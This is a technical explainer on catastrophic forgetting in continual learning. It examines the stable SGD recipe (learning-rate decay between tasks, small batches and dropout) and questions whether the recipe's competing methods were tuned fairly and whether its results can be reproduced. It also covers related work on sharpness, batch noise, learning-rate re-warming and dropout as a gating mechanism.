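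The learning rate is the most obvious explanation. On the MNIST benchmarks it started at 0.1 and nearly halved after every task. By the fifth task it was below naive SGD's constant 0.01, and by the tenth it was below 0.0005, with only one pass through the data to learn the task. On Split CIFAR-100 the rate fell much more slowly and was still above 0.005 at the end. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, since Permuted MNIST had the same schedule as Rotated MNIST and lost much less. But reducing the rate by a fixed factor after each task must eventually stop the network from learning, so anyone using the recipe needs some idea of how many tasks there will be.

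Even so, the stable regime improved average accuracy by 20 to 36 points. Poor learning and forgetting both lower average accuracy, so the networks did end up better overall, but the forgetting figures alone exaggerate the improvement.

### Adding the recipe to other methods

None of the settings in the recipe conflicts with EWC, A-GEM or replay, so you can combine them. Mirzadeh and colleagues tried this on the 20 Rotated MNIST tasks, adding dropout of 0.25, small batches and a learning rate that they multiplied by 0.65 after each task.

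| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy with recipe | Forgetting before | Forgetting with recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 46.3 | 70.8 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| EWC | 48.5 | 61.4 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| A-GEM | 55.3 | 71.1 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Replay | 69.2 | 78.2 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

Every method improved with the recipe, which is probably the paper's most useful practical result. In the main comparison, stable SGD narrowly beat replay without the recipe, but replay with the recipe beat stable SGD by 7.4 points, so storing a few old examples was still worthwhile. A-GEM led SGD by nine points when neither used the recipe but by almost nothing when both did, so its stored examples added very little once the training settings were good.

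With the recipe, EWC scored 9.4 points below SGD. This is strange because EWC behaves just like SGD when its penalty is weak enough, so a well-tuned version should never do much worse. Either the penalty was too strong, or the added settings didn't suit EWC.

### Did the other methods get a fair test?

The other methods were probably not tuned as thoroughly as stable SGD. In the 20-task experiment, the search for stable SGD's settings covered six initial learning rates, five decay factors, two batch sizes and three levels of dropout, or 180 combinations. The listed values allow 24 combinations for EWC and eight each for naive SGD, A-GEM and replay.

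Two of the four conference reviewers of the paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues questioned its results for rival methods. One suspected poor tuning and found it hard to believe that SGD could outperform EWC. The other noticed that some rival methods scored clearly worse than in earlier publications. Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that their search included the best settings from the original papers. This is a partial answer at best, because those settings may not be the best ones in a different setup.

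The replay results support the reviewers' doubts. On Split CIFAR-100, replay beat EWC by only 4.2 points and lost to A-GEM by 3.8. In the earlier experiments by Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, it beat EWC by about 15 points and narrowly beat A-GEM. Differences in setup may explain some of the discrepancy, but replay looks undertuned.

SGD could plausibly beat EWC, however. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018) had already reported an experiment in which plain SGD reached 63.2% and EWC 58.9%. Both sceptical reviewers also thought the 2020 paper's main point, that ordinary settings make a large difference to forgetting, would hold even if the rival methods were stronger. The comparison between stable and naive SGD matters much more to that point than any ranking against EWC or replay.

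### Can other people reproduce it?

A third reviewer of the paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues ran their code and got very different results for stable SGD on 20 tasks:

| | Paper | Reviewer's run |
|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 80.1 | 27.9 |
| Rotated MNIST | 70.8 | 36.0 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 59.9 | 49.6 |

The two MNIST figures are worse than the paper's results for naive SGD. Mirzadeh and colleagues blamed minor typos in the uploaded code and supplied exact commands for two experiments, five-task Rotated MNIST and 20-task Split CIFAR-100. The reviewer reproduced the paper's results with those commands and raised the score, but complained that the results still depended heavily on careful tuning. The conference accepted the paper "after much discussion".

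The reviewer's check supports the Split CIFAR-100 result but doesn't confirm the 20-task MNIST results. The code never became much easier to use. A copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, still directs people who can't reproduce the results to separate instructions. It also promises an updated version, but the project was last changed in March 2023 and is now archived.

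Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2020), much the same team, compare a new method with stable SGD in *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning*, but they almost certainly reused their old numbers for stable SGD instead of replicating the result. The accuracy figures match the earlier ones to the last digit on all three benchmarks, although the paper lists different decay factors and describes five passes on the first Split CIFAR-100 task instead of one. Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021) provide a more independent test in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*, where they ran stable SGD as a baseline and did their own search for settings.

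### What caused the improvement?

The experiments with five and 20 tasks compare whole training regimes. The stable networks had a different initial learning rate, a decaying schedule and dropout, and in the five-task experiment they also used smaller batches. Such a comparison can show that the regime works, but not which parts of it matter or whether it helps by widening the minima. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the techniques "might have other confounding factors" and call for more theoretical work.

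Newer experiments test the settings separately. For example, *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) trains with SGD on Split CIFAR-100 and varies either the initial learning rate or the number of passes over the data. It uses 10 to 100 passes per task, which is much closer to normal training than a single pass.

The weights' distance from the old solution may be a poor explanation of forgetting by itself. In the connectivity paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a network on one task, then continued training one copy on each new task alone and another on all the tasks so far. After five tasks, the jointly trained copy had moved further from the first solution but had forgotten much less of the first task. A regime that keeps the weights close to an old solution therefore doesn't necessarily protect it, because the direction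 of movement matters too, as the second-order formula implies.

The same experiments also showed a limit of that formula. With five passes per task, sequential training moved the weights along the old task's steepest directions, as you would expect from a network that forgets. With 20 passes, the weights no longer moved along those directions, but the network still forgot. The researchers concluded that the curvature had changed during training, so the Hessian at the old minimum was no longer a good guide.

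### Task labels and boundaries

The recipe lowers the learning rate each time one task ends and another begins, so it requires knowing when the task changes. The benchmarks provide this information, but a system learning from a continuous stream of data might not have it.

The task labels on Split CIFAR-100 also made the benchmark easier. Every method in the comparison had them, so they can't explain why stable SGD beat naive SGD, but they do limit how far the result extends. In one experiment in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios*, plain SGD reached 98% accuracy with task labels, but only 19% without them, when it had to distinguish the categories of all the tasks at once. In that harder version, EWC reached 20% and simple replay reached 91%. Mirzadeh and colleagues didn't test their recipe in that version, and training settings alone probably couldn't make up such a large difference.

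### Do larger networks make the recipe unnecessary?

The networks in the 2020 experiments were tiny, and larger ones might forget less anyway. Guha and Lakshman (2024), in *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, tested this by training networks with one hidden layer on five Rotated MNIST tasks. They varied the layer's width from 32 to 65,536 units and kept the other settings fixed.

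| Width | Accuracy just after learning each task | Final average accuracy | Average forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 93.0% | 56.3% | 37.7 points |
| 1,024 | 94.2% | 62.7% | 32.6 points |
| 32,768 | 95.6% | 69.4% | 26.6 points |
| 65,536 | 95.6% | 69.6% | 26.7 points |

Making the network about 2,000 times wider reduced forgetting by only 11 points, and the last doubling didn't reduce it further. Accuracy on new tasks rose slightly, whereas the stable regime reduced forgetting at the expense of new learning. But forgetting barely changed on a rotated version of Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and some of the wider networks forgot more on rotated photographs of house numbers.

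Guha and Lakshman's explanation is that a wider network's weights change less, relative to their size, when it learns a new task. They measured this, then assumed it to prove an upper bound on forgetting that shrinks slowly as width increases. Their results suggest that width won't replace good training settings, but don't show whether the 2020 recipe would help a very wide network as much as it helped a small one.

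Starting from pretrained weights may matter more than size alone. Mehta and colleagues trained two copies of DistilBERT, a small language model, on a sequence of question-classification tasks, one pretrained on general text and the other starting from random weights. Both began with about the same accuracy on the first task, but the pretrained copy forgot much less of it. The 2020 experiments all started from random weights, and a network that already forgets less has less to gain from the recipe.

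### How does it compare with later methods?

Mode connectivity SGD (MC-SGD), introduced in the connectivity paper by Mirzadeh and colleagues, soon outperformed Stable SGD. It looks for weights connected to both the old and new solutions by straight lines of low loss, and it estimates the loss on earlier tasks from one stored example per category per task. Its average accuracy was 85.3% on Permuted MNIST, 82.3% on Rotated MNIST and 63.3% on Split CIFAR-100.

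MC-SGD scored 11.5 points higher than stable SGD on Rotated MNIST, but stable SGD stores no examples. Replay with the recipe is a fairer comparison, and at 78.2% it was only about four points behind MC-SGD. MC-SGD also uses the recipe's stable settings to find the solutions it connects.

More recent results on Split CIFAR-100 are higher. *Prototype Augmented Hypernetworks for Continual Learning* (2025) reports 74.5% accuracy and 1.7 points of forgetting for a method that uses a second network to generate task-specific weights. The setups differ too much to compare this directly with stable SGD's 59.9%. A-GEM, for example, scores 59.8% in the 2025 results and 50.7% in the 2020 ones.

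Later work also suggests that a network can forget less without learning new tasks less well. *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (2026) studies how far training should move the weights on each task. Its adaptive method increased average accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 by 4.8% and reduced forgetting by 3.8%, and it improved accuracy on the current task on all four main datasets. Stable SGD, by contrast, follows the same schedule however hard the next task is.

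## What do learning-rate decay between tasks and small batches contribute?

A high learning rate reduces forgetting by keeping training out of sharp regions of the loss surface, but it also increases forgetting by moving the weights further at each step. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore start with a high learning rate and decay it between tasks. Small batches involve a similar tradeoff, but there is much less evidence that they help.

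### Why a high learning rate rules out sharp minima

Take a loss with a single weight, a minimum at zero and a curvature of h, so that L(w) = ½hw². The gradient is hw, and one step of gradient descent gives

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta h w = (1 - \eta h)\,w$$

Each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηh. The weight approaches the minimum only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

$$h < \frac{2}{\eta}$$

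At a learning rate of 0.1, the curvature limit is 20. If the curvature is 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weight jumps over the minimum but lands half as far away. If the curvature is 25, the factor is −1.5, and every jump takes the weight further from the minimum. Lowering the rate to 0.01 raises the limit to 200, so training can settle in either minimum.

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that training often reaches this limit. When every step uses the whole training set, sharpness rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there while the loss keeps falling unevenly. If the loss were a parabola, going past that point would make the weights diverge, but a network's loss has a different shape and training continues. The learning rate therefore approximately sets the sharpness as well as capping it, so a rate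 ten times higher gives a sharpness about ten times lower.

Sharpness doesn't always rise. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), it rises only when it starts below the level at which it would stabilise and the effective learning rate is low enough for it to grow. The limit also depends on the optimiser. For full-batch Adam at its standard settings, *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) gives a limit of about 38/η on the sharpness of a rescaled version of the Hessian.

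The recipe has a potential drawback because lowering the learning rate between tasks raises the limit on sharpness, so later tasks can end in sharper minima than the first one did.

### Why lowering the rate can still help

In the earlier toy example, task A has its minimum at w = 1 and task B has a loss of (w − 3)². Training on B multiplies the distance from 3 by 1 − 2η at each step. Here is the result of starting at A's minimum and training on B:

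| Learning rate | Steps on B | Final weight | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.79 | 3.19 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1.37 | 0.13 | 2.67 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

After ten steps, the lower rate almost eliminates forgetting, but only because the network has barely learned B. With enough steps, the network still forgets everything. In a network with many solutions to B, small steps might also lead to a nearer one, but a toy model with one weight can't show that.

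We can put both effects of the learning rate into the bound from the second-order argument, ½λ‖Δw‖². Suppose task 1 ends at the edge of stability, so that λ = 2/η₁. Task 2 then takes n steps at rate η₂, with gradients no longer than g, so the weights move at most nη₂g. The bound becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{2}{\eta_1}\,(n\,\eta_2\,g)^2 = \frac{\eta_2^2}{\eta_1}\,(n\,g)^2$$

Doubling the learning rate on task 1 halves the bound, and halving the rate on task 2 cuts it to a quarter, which supports starting with a high rate and then decaying it. A low rate throughout isn't obviously worse than a high one, because the bound is proportional to the rate when η₁ and η₂ are equal. The lower rate leads to a sharper minimum, but the shorter displacement more than makes up for this. These results assume that training on task 2 stops before it converges. After convergence, extra steps at either rate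 hardly move the weights, and displacement depends on where the new minimum is.

### The schedule over twenty tasks

With a starting learning rate of 0.1 and a decay factor of 0.8 per task, the "stable" network trains at a higher rate than naive SGD's constant 0.01 for the first eleven tasks and at a lower rate from task 12 on. By task 20, its rate is 0.1 × 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 0.0014.

In their preprint, Mirzadeh and colleagues mark this as the chosen schedule for 20 tasks on both MNIST and Split CIFAR-100, which differs from the separate schedules tabulated earlier.

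Adding up the learning rates over tasks 2 to 20 gives a rough measure of how far training could carry the weights after task 1. The sum is 0.39 for this schedule and 0.19 for naive SGD. If both networks used batches of 10, the stable one had about twice as much movement available, and yet it forgot only between a sixth and a quarter as much, depending on the benchmark. Small steps can't explain that. (The search also allowed batches of 64, which would mean far fewer steps and reverse the comparison.)

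Decay may still have helped, relative to staying at 0.1. Under exponential decay, the learning rates of all the tasks after task k add up to at most

$$\eta_k\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = \eta_k\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

Multiplying the learning rate by 0.8 after each task keeps the sum of the rates for all tasks after task k below 4ηₖ, where ηₖ is the rate used for task k. If gradients are of similar size across tasks, the later updates therefore add up to no more than four tasks' worth at rate ηₖ, however many tasks follow. With a constant rate, the first of twenty tasks is followed by nineteen tasks' worth of updates at that same rate.

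### How much comes from smaller steps?

The two-by-two experiment by Mirzadeh and colleagues switched the regime separately on each task. The regime on task 1 mattered more, which favours width. But each switch changed several settings at once, and the learning rate probably didn't change in the expected direction. In the preprint's settings for five tasks, the stable rate on task 2 is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, while the naive rate is 0.01. If the two-by-two experiment used similar rates, the stable regime took larger steps on task 2, and sixteen times as many, yet moved the weights less. Dropout is a more likely reason for the smaller movement.

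*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) gives a cleaner test using language models. It fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5 on chemistry questions and then on choosing and calling software tools, changing only the settings for the second task. With a higher learning rate and larger batches, the model reached 64% on tool use but forgot the chemistry catastrophically. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, it learned tool use and retained the chemistry. Both runs started from the same chemistry solution, so its width can't explain the difference.

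The lower rate reduced new learning only slightly. After training on tool use alone, the model scored 1.0 percentage point lower on the new task with the gentler settings, but 9.3 points higher on a collection of older abilities. This trade-off is much better than in the toy example, and it suggests that the high rate harmed older abilities more than learning the task required.

However, forgetting doesn't seem to depend simply on how far the weights move. Joshi and colleagues measured this distance in three ways and found no noticeable difference between runs that forgot catastrophically and runs that didn't. A lower learning rate may instead help by changing the direction in which the weights move, or by avoiding a few harmful steps, but Joshi and colleagues don't offer an explanation.

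### Evidence from when an example is seen

Two studies show the effect of smaller steps in more detail by inserting particular examples into training and tracking how well the network remembers them. Both lower the learning rate within a single task, so they don't test forgetting between tasks, but later updates can still make the network forget the earlier examples.

In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained an image network for 90 passes over ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and cut the learning rate tenfold at pass 60. They counted an example as forgotten when a privacy attack could no longer detect that the network had trained on it. Examples inserted just before the cut remained detectable for significantly longer than examples inserted just after it.

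Pagliardini, Ablin and Grangier (2024), in *The AdEMAMix Optimizer*, found what looks like the opposite. They trained a language model with 110 million weights, holding the learning rate constant for 247,000 steps after a short warm-up and then lowering it steadily over 50,000. They inserted a batch of text at different points in training and compared the model's loss on that batch with the loss of a model that had never seen it. At the end of training, the losses differed only when the batch had been inserted during the decay.

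The results are consistent with each other if you measure later updates against the size of the update that taught the example. An example seen just before a tenfold cut in the learning rate gets a full-sized update, and the next 10,000 updates can undo only about as much of it as 1,000 full-sized ones. An example seen just after the cut gets an update a tenth as large, and every later update is the same size. In the language model, if the rate falls to zero, the updates after a batch seen 100,000 steps before the decay are equivalent to 125,000 updates of that batch's size. For a batch seen halfway through the decay, the equivalent is 12,500.

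This would also explain why Jagielski and colleagues found that the learning rate itself mostly made little difference. Raising it throughout training enlarges the original update and the later ones equally. On this account, forgetting depends on how much the rate falls after the model trains on the example. This is also fairly good evidence that step size has an effect that doesn't depend on width, at least for memorised details.

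### What small batches do

A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient. Let σ² be the variance of the gradient from one example, so that a batch of B examples has a variance of σ²/B. Each step multiplies the gradient by η, so n independent steps add noise with a total variance of nη²σ²/B. If the average gradient has length g and keeps pointing the same way, the weights travel D = nηg in that time. Substituting for n gives

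$$\text{noise variance} = \frac{D\,\sigma^2}{g}\cdot\frac{\eta}{B}$$

For a given distance travelled, the noise depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Doubling both leaves it unchanged.

Noise also makes sharp minima harder to stay in. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the average curvature is 18, just under the limit of 20. Each step of full-batch descent multiplies the weight's offset from the minimum by −0.8, so the weight converges. If half the batches instead have a curvature of 0 and the other half 36, a step on a flat batch leaves the weight where it is, and a step on a steep batch multiplies its offset by −2.6. The weight then diverges, even though the average curvature is still 18. Larger batches average out these differences, so training can stay in a minimum whose curvature is closer to the full-batch limit.

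Real networks behave in much this way. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) introduces batch sharpness, the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient. In SGD, batch sharpness settles at 2/η, while sharpness on the full dataset stays below that level. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a mechanism for the gap.

The sharpness figures from the two-by-two experiment fit this explanation only loosely. At the preprint's starting rates for five tasks, 0.1 and 0.01, the full-batch limit on sharpness would be 20 for the stable regime and 200 for the plastic one, but the measured values were 2.2 and 7.7. The stable network's batches of 16 may help explain why it ended so far below its limit. The plastic network used batches of 256 and may not have trained for long enough to reach the edge of stability, in which case the edge of stability doesn't explain its sharpness.

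### Should batches shrink or grow as tasks go by?

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest lowering the learning rate only slightly on each later task and also reducing the batch size. They cite Smith, Kindermans and Le's *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size* (2017) for this idea, but that paper proposes increasing the batch size instead of lowering the learning rate.

The ratio shows the difference clearly. The table below gives figures for one pass through 60,000 examples, starting from a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 64.

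| Change | Learning rate | Batch size | Ratio η/B | Updates per pass | Sum of rates per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 64 | 0.0016 | 938 | 94 |
| Halve the rate | 0.05 | 64 | 0.0008 | 938 | 47 |
| Double the batch | 0.1 | 128 | 0.0008 | 469 | 47 |
| Halve the batch | 0.1 | 32 | 0.0031 | 1,875 | 188 |
| Halve both | 0.05 | 32 | 0.0016 | 1,875 | 94 |

Doubling the batch size lowers the noise ratio just as halving the learning rate does, so either can replace the other. Halving the batch size raises the ratio and cancels the effect of a lower learning rate.

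The last column shows a second problem. The learning rates over one pass through N examples sum to the number of updates times the rate, or Nη/B, so the ratio η/B affects both the noise and how far the weights can move. Shrinking the batch on later tasks might help those tasks reach wide minima, but it also lets the weights move further from the old solutions. Smith and colleagues' version makes more sense for protecting earlier tasks. The mix-up probably had little effect on the results, because Mirzadeh and colleagues list a single batch size for each run.

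### Experiments that vary the batch size

Few experiments isolate the effect of batch size on forgetting, and neither of the main comparisons by Mirzadeh and colleagues does.

*Adapt Your Teacher* (2023) comes closer. It splits CIFAR-100 into ten tasks and varies the batch size, retuning the learning rate each time. The method being tested is a form of knowledge distillation, which trains the network to keep its outputs close to those of its older self. These are the results for the standard version, in per cent:

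| Batch size | Final accuracy | Final forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 28.9 | 32.6 |
| 64 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| 128 | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| 256 | 25.1 | 40.1 |

The largest batch was clearly the worst, but among the other three, forgetting fell slightly as batch size increased. These results somewhat support avoiding very large batches, but they don't support making batches as small as possible. Retuning the learning rate was the right choice for a practical comparison, but the rate may therefore have differed between rows.

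*Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty* (2026) also reports that larger batches lower average accuracy on three split image benchmarks. But it tests its own method, which explicitly limits forgetting, and average accuracy can fall because the network learns less or because it forgets more.

In the language-model experiments by Joshi and colleagues, smaller batches generally matched or improved learning on the new task without extra forgetting, as long as the learning rate stayed below the level where catastrophic forgetting began. They attribute the better learning to the larger number of updates, since every run made two passes through the data. They suggest that above that level, larger batches can help by steadying the updates. These results suggest that small batches are useful mainly because they provide the many updates that a low learning rate requires.

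To separate the effect of noise from that of the number of updates, an experiment would have to vary the batch size while fixing both the learning rate and the number of steps. The small-batch network would then see less data, so the networks would also have to be compared at equal performance on the new task. Hoffer and colleagues raised the same problem in the debate over generalisation, but the separate effects on forgetting remain largely untested.

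### What would the best schedule look like?

Exponential decay is convenient, but the second-order argument doesn't favour it over other decay schedules. For a network with one weight, we can work out the best schedule exactly. Suppose each task k has the loss (w − mₖ)², and we want the lowest total loss across all tasks after the last one. The best final weight is the average of all the mₖ. Training can reach it without storing old data by moving the weight all the way to m₁ on the first task, halfway to m₂ on the second, a third of the way to m₃ on the third, and so on. With minima at 1, 3 and 8, the weight goes from 1 to 2 to 4, which is the average of the three minima.

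As long as the steps are small, the fraction moved is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the rate should fall approximately as 1/k. By task 20 it would be 5% of its initial value, compared with 1.4% under exponential decay with a factor of 0.8. The exponential schedule is higher at first but falls below the 1/k schedule from task 13. The sum of 1/k grows without limit, so the weight can always move as far as a new task requires, whereas the sum of an exponential schedule is finite, which eventually limits how far the weight can move. A real network can do much better than average its old solutions, and its tasks differ in curvature.

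Mignacco and Mori (2025), in *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning*, show how to find optimal schedules for small neural networks. They study a two-layer network that learns from a stream of fresh examples. When the number of inputs is very large, a few quantities describe the whole state of training, such as the overlap between the network's weights and those of a "teacher" network that generates the right answers. These quantities follow ordinary differential equations, with the learning rate or the choice of which task to train on next as a control. Standard methods from control theory then find the schedule that gives the lowest final error.

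They distinguish this from choosing the best rate at each moment, which improves on a constant rate but doesn't necessarily give the best final result. This matters because the rate that learns the current task fastest may also cause the most forgetting of earlier ones. They work through examples on the order of easy and hard training data, dropout, and removing noise from images, but refer to earlier work for learning rates in a sequence of tasks. The method requires the tasks to be known in advance, which limits its practical use, but it could show how far a simple decay rule falls short.

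### When the rate has to rise again

A learning rate that only falls eventually stops the network from learning. Under the example schedule, the rate on task 20 is about a seventieth of the initial one, so the network needs about seventy times as many steps to move its weights the same distance. This differs from loss of plasticity because raising the rate would restore learning immediately. Extra training doesn't always make up for a low rate. Joshi and colleagues found that a third pass at a low rate helped only marginally and didn't match the gains from two passes at a higher one.

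Developers of large models often face this problem when they continue pretraining on new data. The usual schedule lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve to near zero. To learn from a new dataset, developers raise the rate again, which is called re-warming, and then repeat the curve. Re-warming lets the model learn, but the large steps can also make it forget.

An "infinite" schedule avoids the rise. After a warm-up, the learning rate falls to a moderate level and stays there as long as new data arrive. To produce a version for release, developers save a copy of the weights, train while lowering the rate to its minimum, and later resume training from the saved copy.

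*Beyond Cosine Decay* (2025) compares the two schedules. In one experiment, an image model learned to fill in hidden patches of photographs from ImageNet, then of scenes, then of satellite images. The researchers measured what it retained by training a simple classifier on its internal features. Accuracy on ImageNet was as follows, in per cent:

| | After ImageNet | After all three | After all three, with 5% replay |
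|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated cosine | 60.3 | 33.4 | 54.4 |
| Infinite | 59.7 | 36.4 | 57.5 |

Without replay, the infinite schedule kept about three points more on ImageNet than the other schedule and scored almost the same on the satellite images (62.1 against 62.3). It still lost 23 points on ImageNet, but a small amount of replay prevented most of the loss under either schedule.

The same paper trained a language model with 570 million weights on 100 billion tokens (word fragments) of web text and then on 100 billion tokens of computer code. Without replay, average accuracy on general language benchmarks was 38.6% with repeated cosine and 40.1% with an infinite schedule held at a rate of 0.0001, but the model learned the code slightly less well with the infinite schedule. Holding the rate at 0.0002 instead brought the loss on code close to that of the cosine schedule and lowered the benchmark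 score to 39.3%. When half of the second dataset was replayed web text, the scores rose to between 46.4% and 46.8%, and the choice of schedule hardly mattered.

Part of the advantage probably comes from smaller steps on the new data. The cosine schedule peaked at 0.0003, three times the constant rate that caused the least forgetting, and in both the image and language experiments without replay, lower constant rates caused less forgetting. But the infinite schedule at 0.0002 also caused less forgetting than the cosine schedule, even though the cosine schedule's average rate was lower, at about 0.00017. Avoiding the peak may therefore reduce forgetting regardless of the average rate. The two schedules also resumed from different weights, because the cosine model had already gone through a full decay before training on the new data, and a decay at the end of pretraining can affect later forgetting.

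## Why does dropout reduce forgetting, and does weight decay do the same?

Dropout usually leaves a network more accurate after a sequence of tasks, but it doesn't always reduce forgetting. Researchers have attributed its benefit to larger networks, to different tasks using different units, and to wider minima. Weight decay tends to increase forgetting, although it can help a language model learn new tasks.

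### Dropout and network size

Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on one task and then on another. They compared SGD with and without dropout for four activation functions (the rules that turn a unit's input into its output). For each combination, they tried many random settings, including different layer sizes, and plotted the lowest error on the old task at each level of error on the new one. This curve, called the learning-forgetting frontier, prevents a method from looking good merely because it learned little of the new task.

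The experiments used three pairs of tasks: MNIST followed by a permuted version of it, judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews for one type of product and then for another, and a dissimilar pair that combined Amazon reviews with MNIST digits. Dropout gave the best frontier on all three pairs, while the ranking of the activation functions changed from pair to pair.

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the reduction in forgetting to capacity. Dropout limits overfitting, so the best network can be larger, which leaves more room for both tasks. Dropout never made the best network smaller on the shuffled digits or the two sets of reviews. On the dissimilar pair, it made the best network smaller for most activation functions but still reduced forgetting, so they concluded that dropout must also help in some way they couldn't explain.

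Size alone also seems too weak to explain the benefit, given how little extra width reduced forgetting in the experiments by Guha and Lakshman.

### Do different tasks use different units?

*Dropout as an Implicit Gating Mechanism For Continual Learning* (Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and Ghasemzadeh, 2020) proposes that dropout makes each unit very active on some tasks and nearly silent on others, as if a gate opened and closed it. Training on a new task then mostly changes units that the old task doesn't use.

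Part of their argument concerns the noise that dropout adds to a unit's input. If input j contributes wⱼsⱼ, and dropout keeps each input with probability p, the variance of the total is

$$p(1-p)\sum_j w_j^2 s_j^2$$

(The paper prints p(p − 1), which would make the variance negative.) They argue that a stable network keeps this variance low, and that this makes activity sparse. But the experimenter fixes p, so training can lower the variance only by changing the weights and activations. For a given total input, the variance is lowest when many inputs contribute equally. At p = 0.5, one input that contributes 1 gives a variance of 0.25, while ten that contribute 0.1 each give 0.025. The formula therefore favours redundancy at least as much as selectivity, so the case for gating depends on the experiments.

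They trained small networks on five MNIST tasks in three settings:

- no dropout and a constant learning rate
- dropout of 0.25, with learning-rate decay between tasks
- dropout of 0.5, with learning-rate decay between tasks

Forgetting slowed with each step down the list, and so did learning on new tasks. In their main comparison, which used dropout of 0.5 and multiplied the learning rate by 0.8 after each task, final accuracy was as follows, in per cent:

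| | Task 1 | Task 5 | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, plain SGD | 60.6 | 92.4 | 79.6 |
| Permuted MNIST, dropout and decay | 88.2 | 89.9 | 90.0 |
| Rotated MNIST, plain SGD | 65.9 | 94.1 | 84.2 |
| Rotated MNIST, dropout and decay | 81.1 | 92.8 | 89.7 |

With 20 tasks, the stable network reached 78.7% average accuracy with forgetting of 0.13, compared with 59.2% and 0.39 for the plastic one. Adding the forgetting back to the average accuracy, as before, gives an average best accuracy of about 91% for the stable network and 96% for the plastic one. Weaker learning therefore accounts for perhaps a fifth of the reduction in forgetting.

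These results don't isolate the effect of dropout, because every run with dropout also used learning-rate decay, which Mirzadeh and colleagues say helped "dramatically" on its own. Comparing dropout of 0.25 with 0.5 would help if the decay were the same in both, but the captions suggest that the decay was stronger at 0.5. The plain SGD figures also come from a different paper.

The activation patterns are more direct evidence of gating. After training on five Permuted MNIST tasks, the researchers counted how often each of the 100 units in the first layer fired on each task's images. Without dropout, almost every unit was very active on every task. With dropout, many units were active on some tasks and quiet on others, and the pattern for task 1 was much the same after task 5 as after task 1. But learning-rate decay could also have preserved that pattern, and the researchers show no equivalent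 comparison for the plastic network. They also didn't switch off the units that fired on task 1 to check whether performance on that task depended on them.

Deliberately gating units by task does seem to reduce forgetting. Guha and Lakshman gave each task a random subset of the units in each layer. If each unit has a one-half chance of selection, two tasks share a quarter of the units on average, and with a one-tenth chance they share 1%. Their theory predicts less forgetting as the subsets shrink, and their experiments roughly agreed. Dropout instead draws a new subset for every example, so any task-specific gates would have to emerge from training.

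### Does dropout lead to wider minima?

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue in their paper on training regimes that dropout widens the minimum. They rely on *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout* (Wei, Kakade and Ma, 2020), which works out what dropout adds to the loss on average.

Suppose dropout sets a unit's activation h to zero with probability q and otherwise scales it up to h/(1 − q), which keeps its average at h. The variance of this noise is h²q/(1 − q). To second order, the noise raises the average loss by half its variance times the curvature. Over all the units in a layer, this gives

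$$R \approx \frac{q}{2(1-q)}\sum_k H_{kk}\,h_k^2$$

where Hₖₖ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the activation of unit k. Training with dropout minimises the ordinary loss plus R, so it favours solutions where the loss curves gently as the activations change. (Both papers print q − 1 instead of 1 − q, which would make R negative and reward curvature.)

Take a network with a single hidden unit. Its input is 1, its incoming weight is w and its outgoing weight is v, so its activation is w and its output is vw. If the target is 1, the loss is (vw − 1)², and its curvature with respect to the activation is 2v². At q = 0.5 the penalty is

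$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2v^2\cdot w^2 = (vw)^2$$

If a single unit supplies the correct output of 1, the dropout penalty is 1. If ten units each supply a tenth of the output, the penalty is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, so dropout encourages the network to spread the output over redundant units. This could well protect an old task. If later training wipes out the contribution of one of the ten units, the output falls to 0.9 and the loss rises to 0.01, compared with a loss of 1 when the only unit is wiped out.

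However, the bound on forgetting depends on curvature with respect to the weights. The two kinds of curvature needn't be tightly correlated, although Mirzadeh and colleagues describe them that way. In the one-unit network, v = w = 1 and v = 10, w = 0.1 both give the correct output and the same dropout penalty. The sharpness, 2(v² + w²), is 4 at the first solution and about 200 at the second, so the dropout penalty doesn't favour the flatter one.

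Dropout also makes each update noisier, much as a small batch does. To separate this noise from the penalty, Wei and colleagues averaged each update over several random choices of dropped units. This reduces the noise but leaves the average penalty unchanged. Small recurrent language models trained this way predicted new text less well, and adding the noise back restored their performance.

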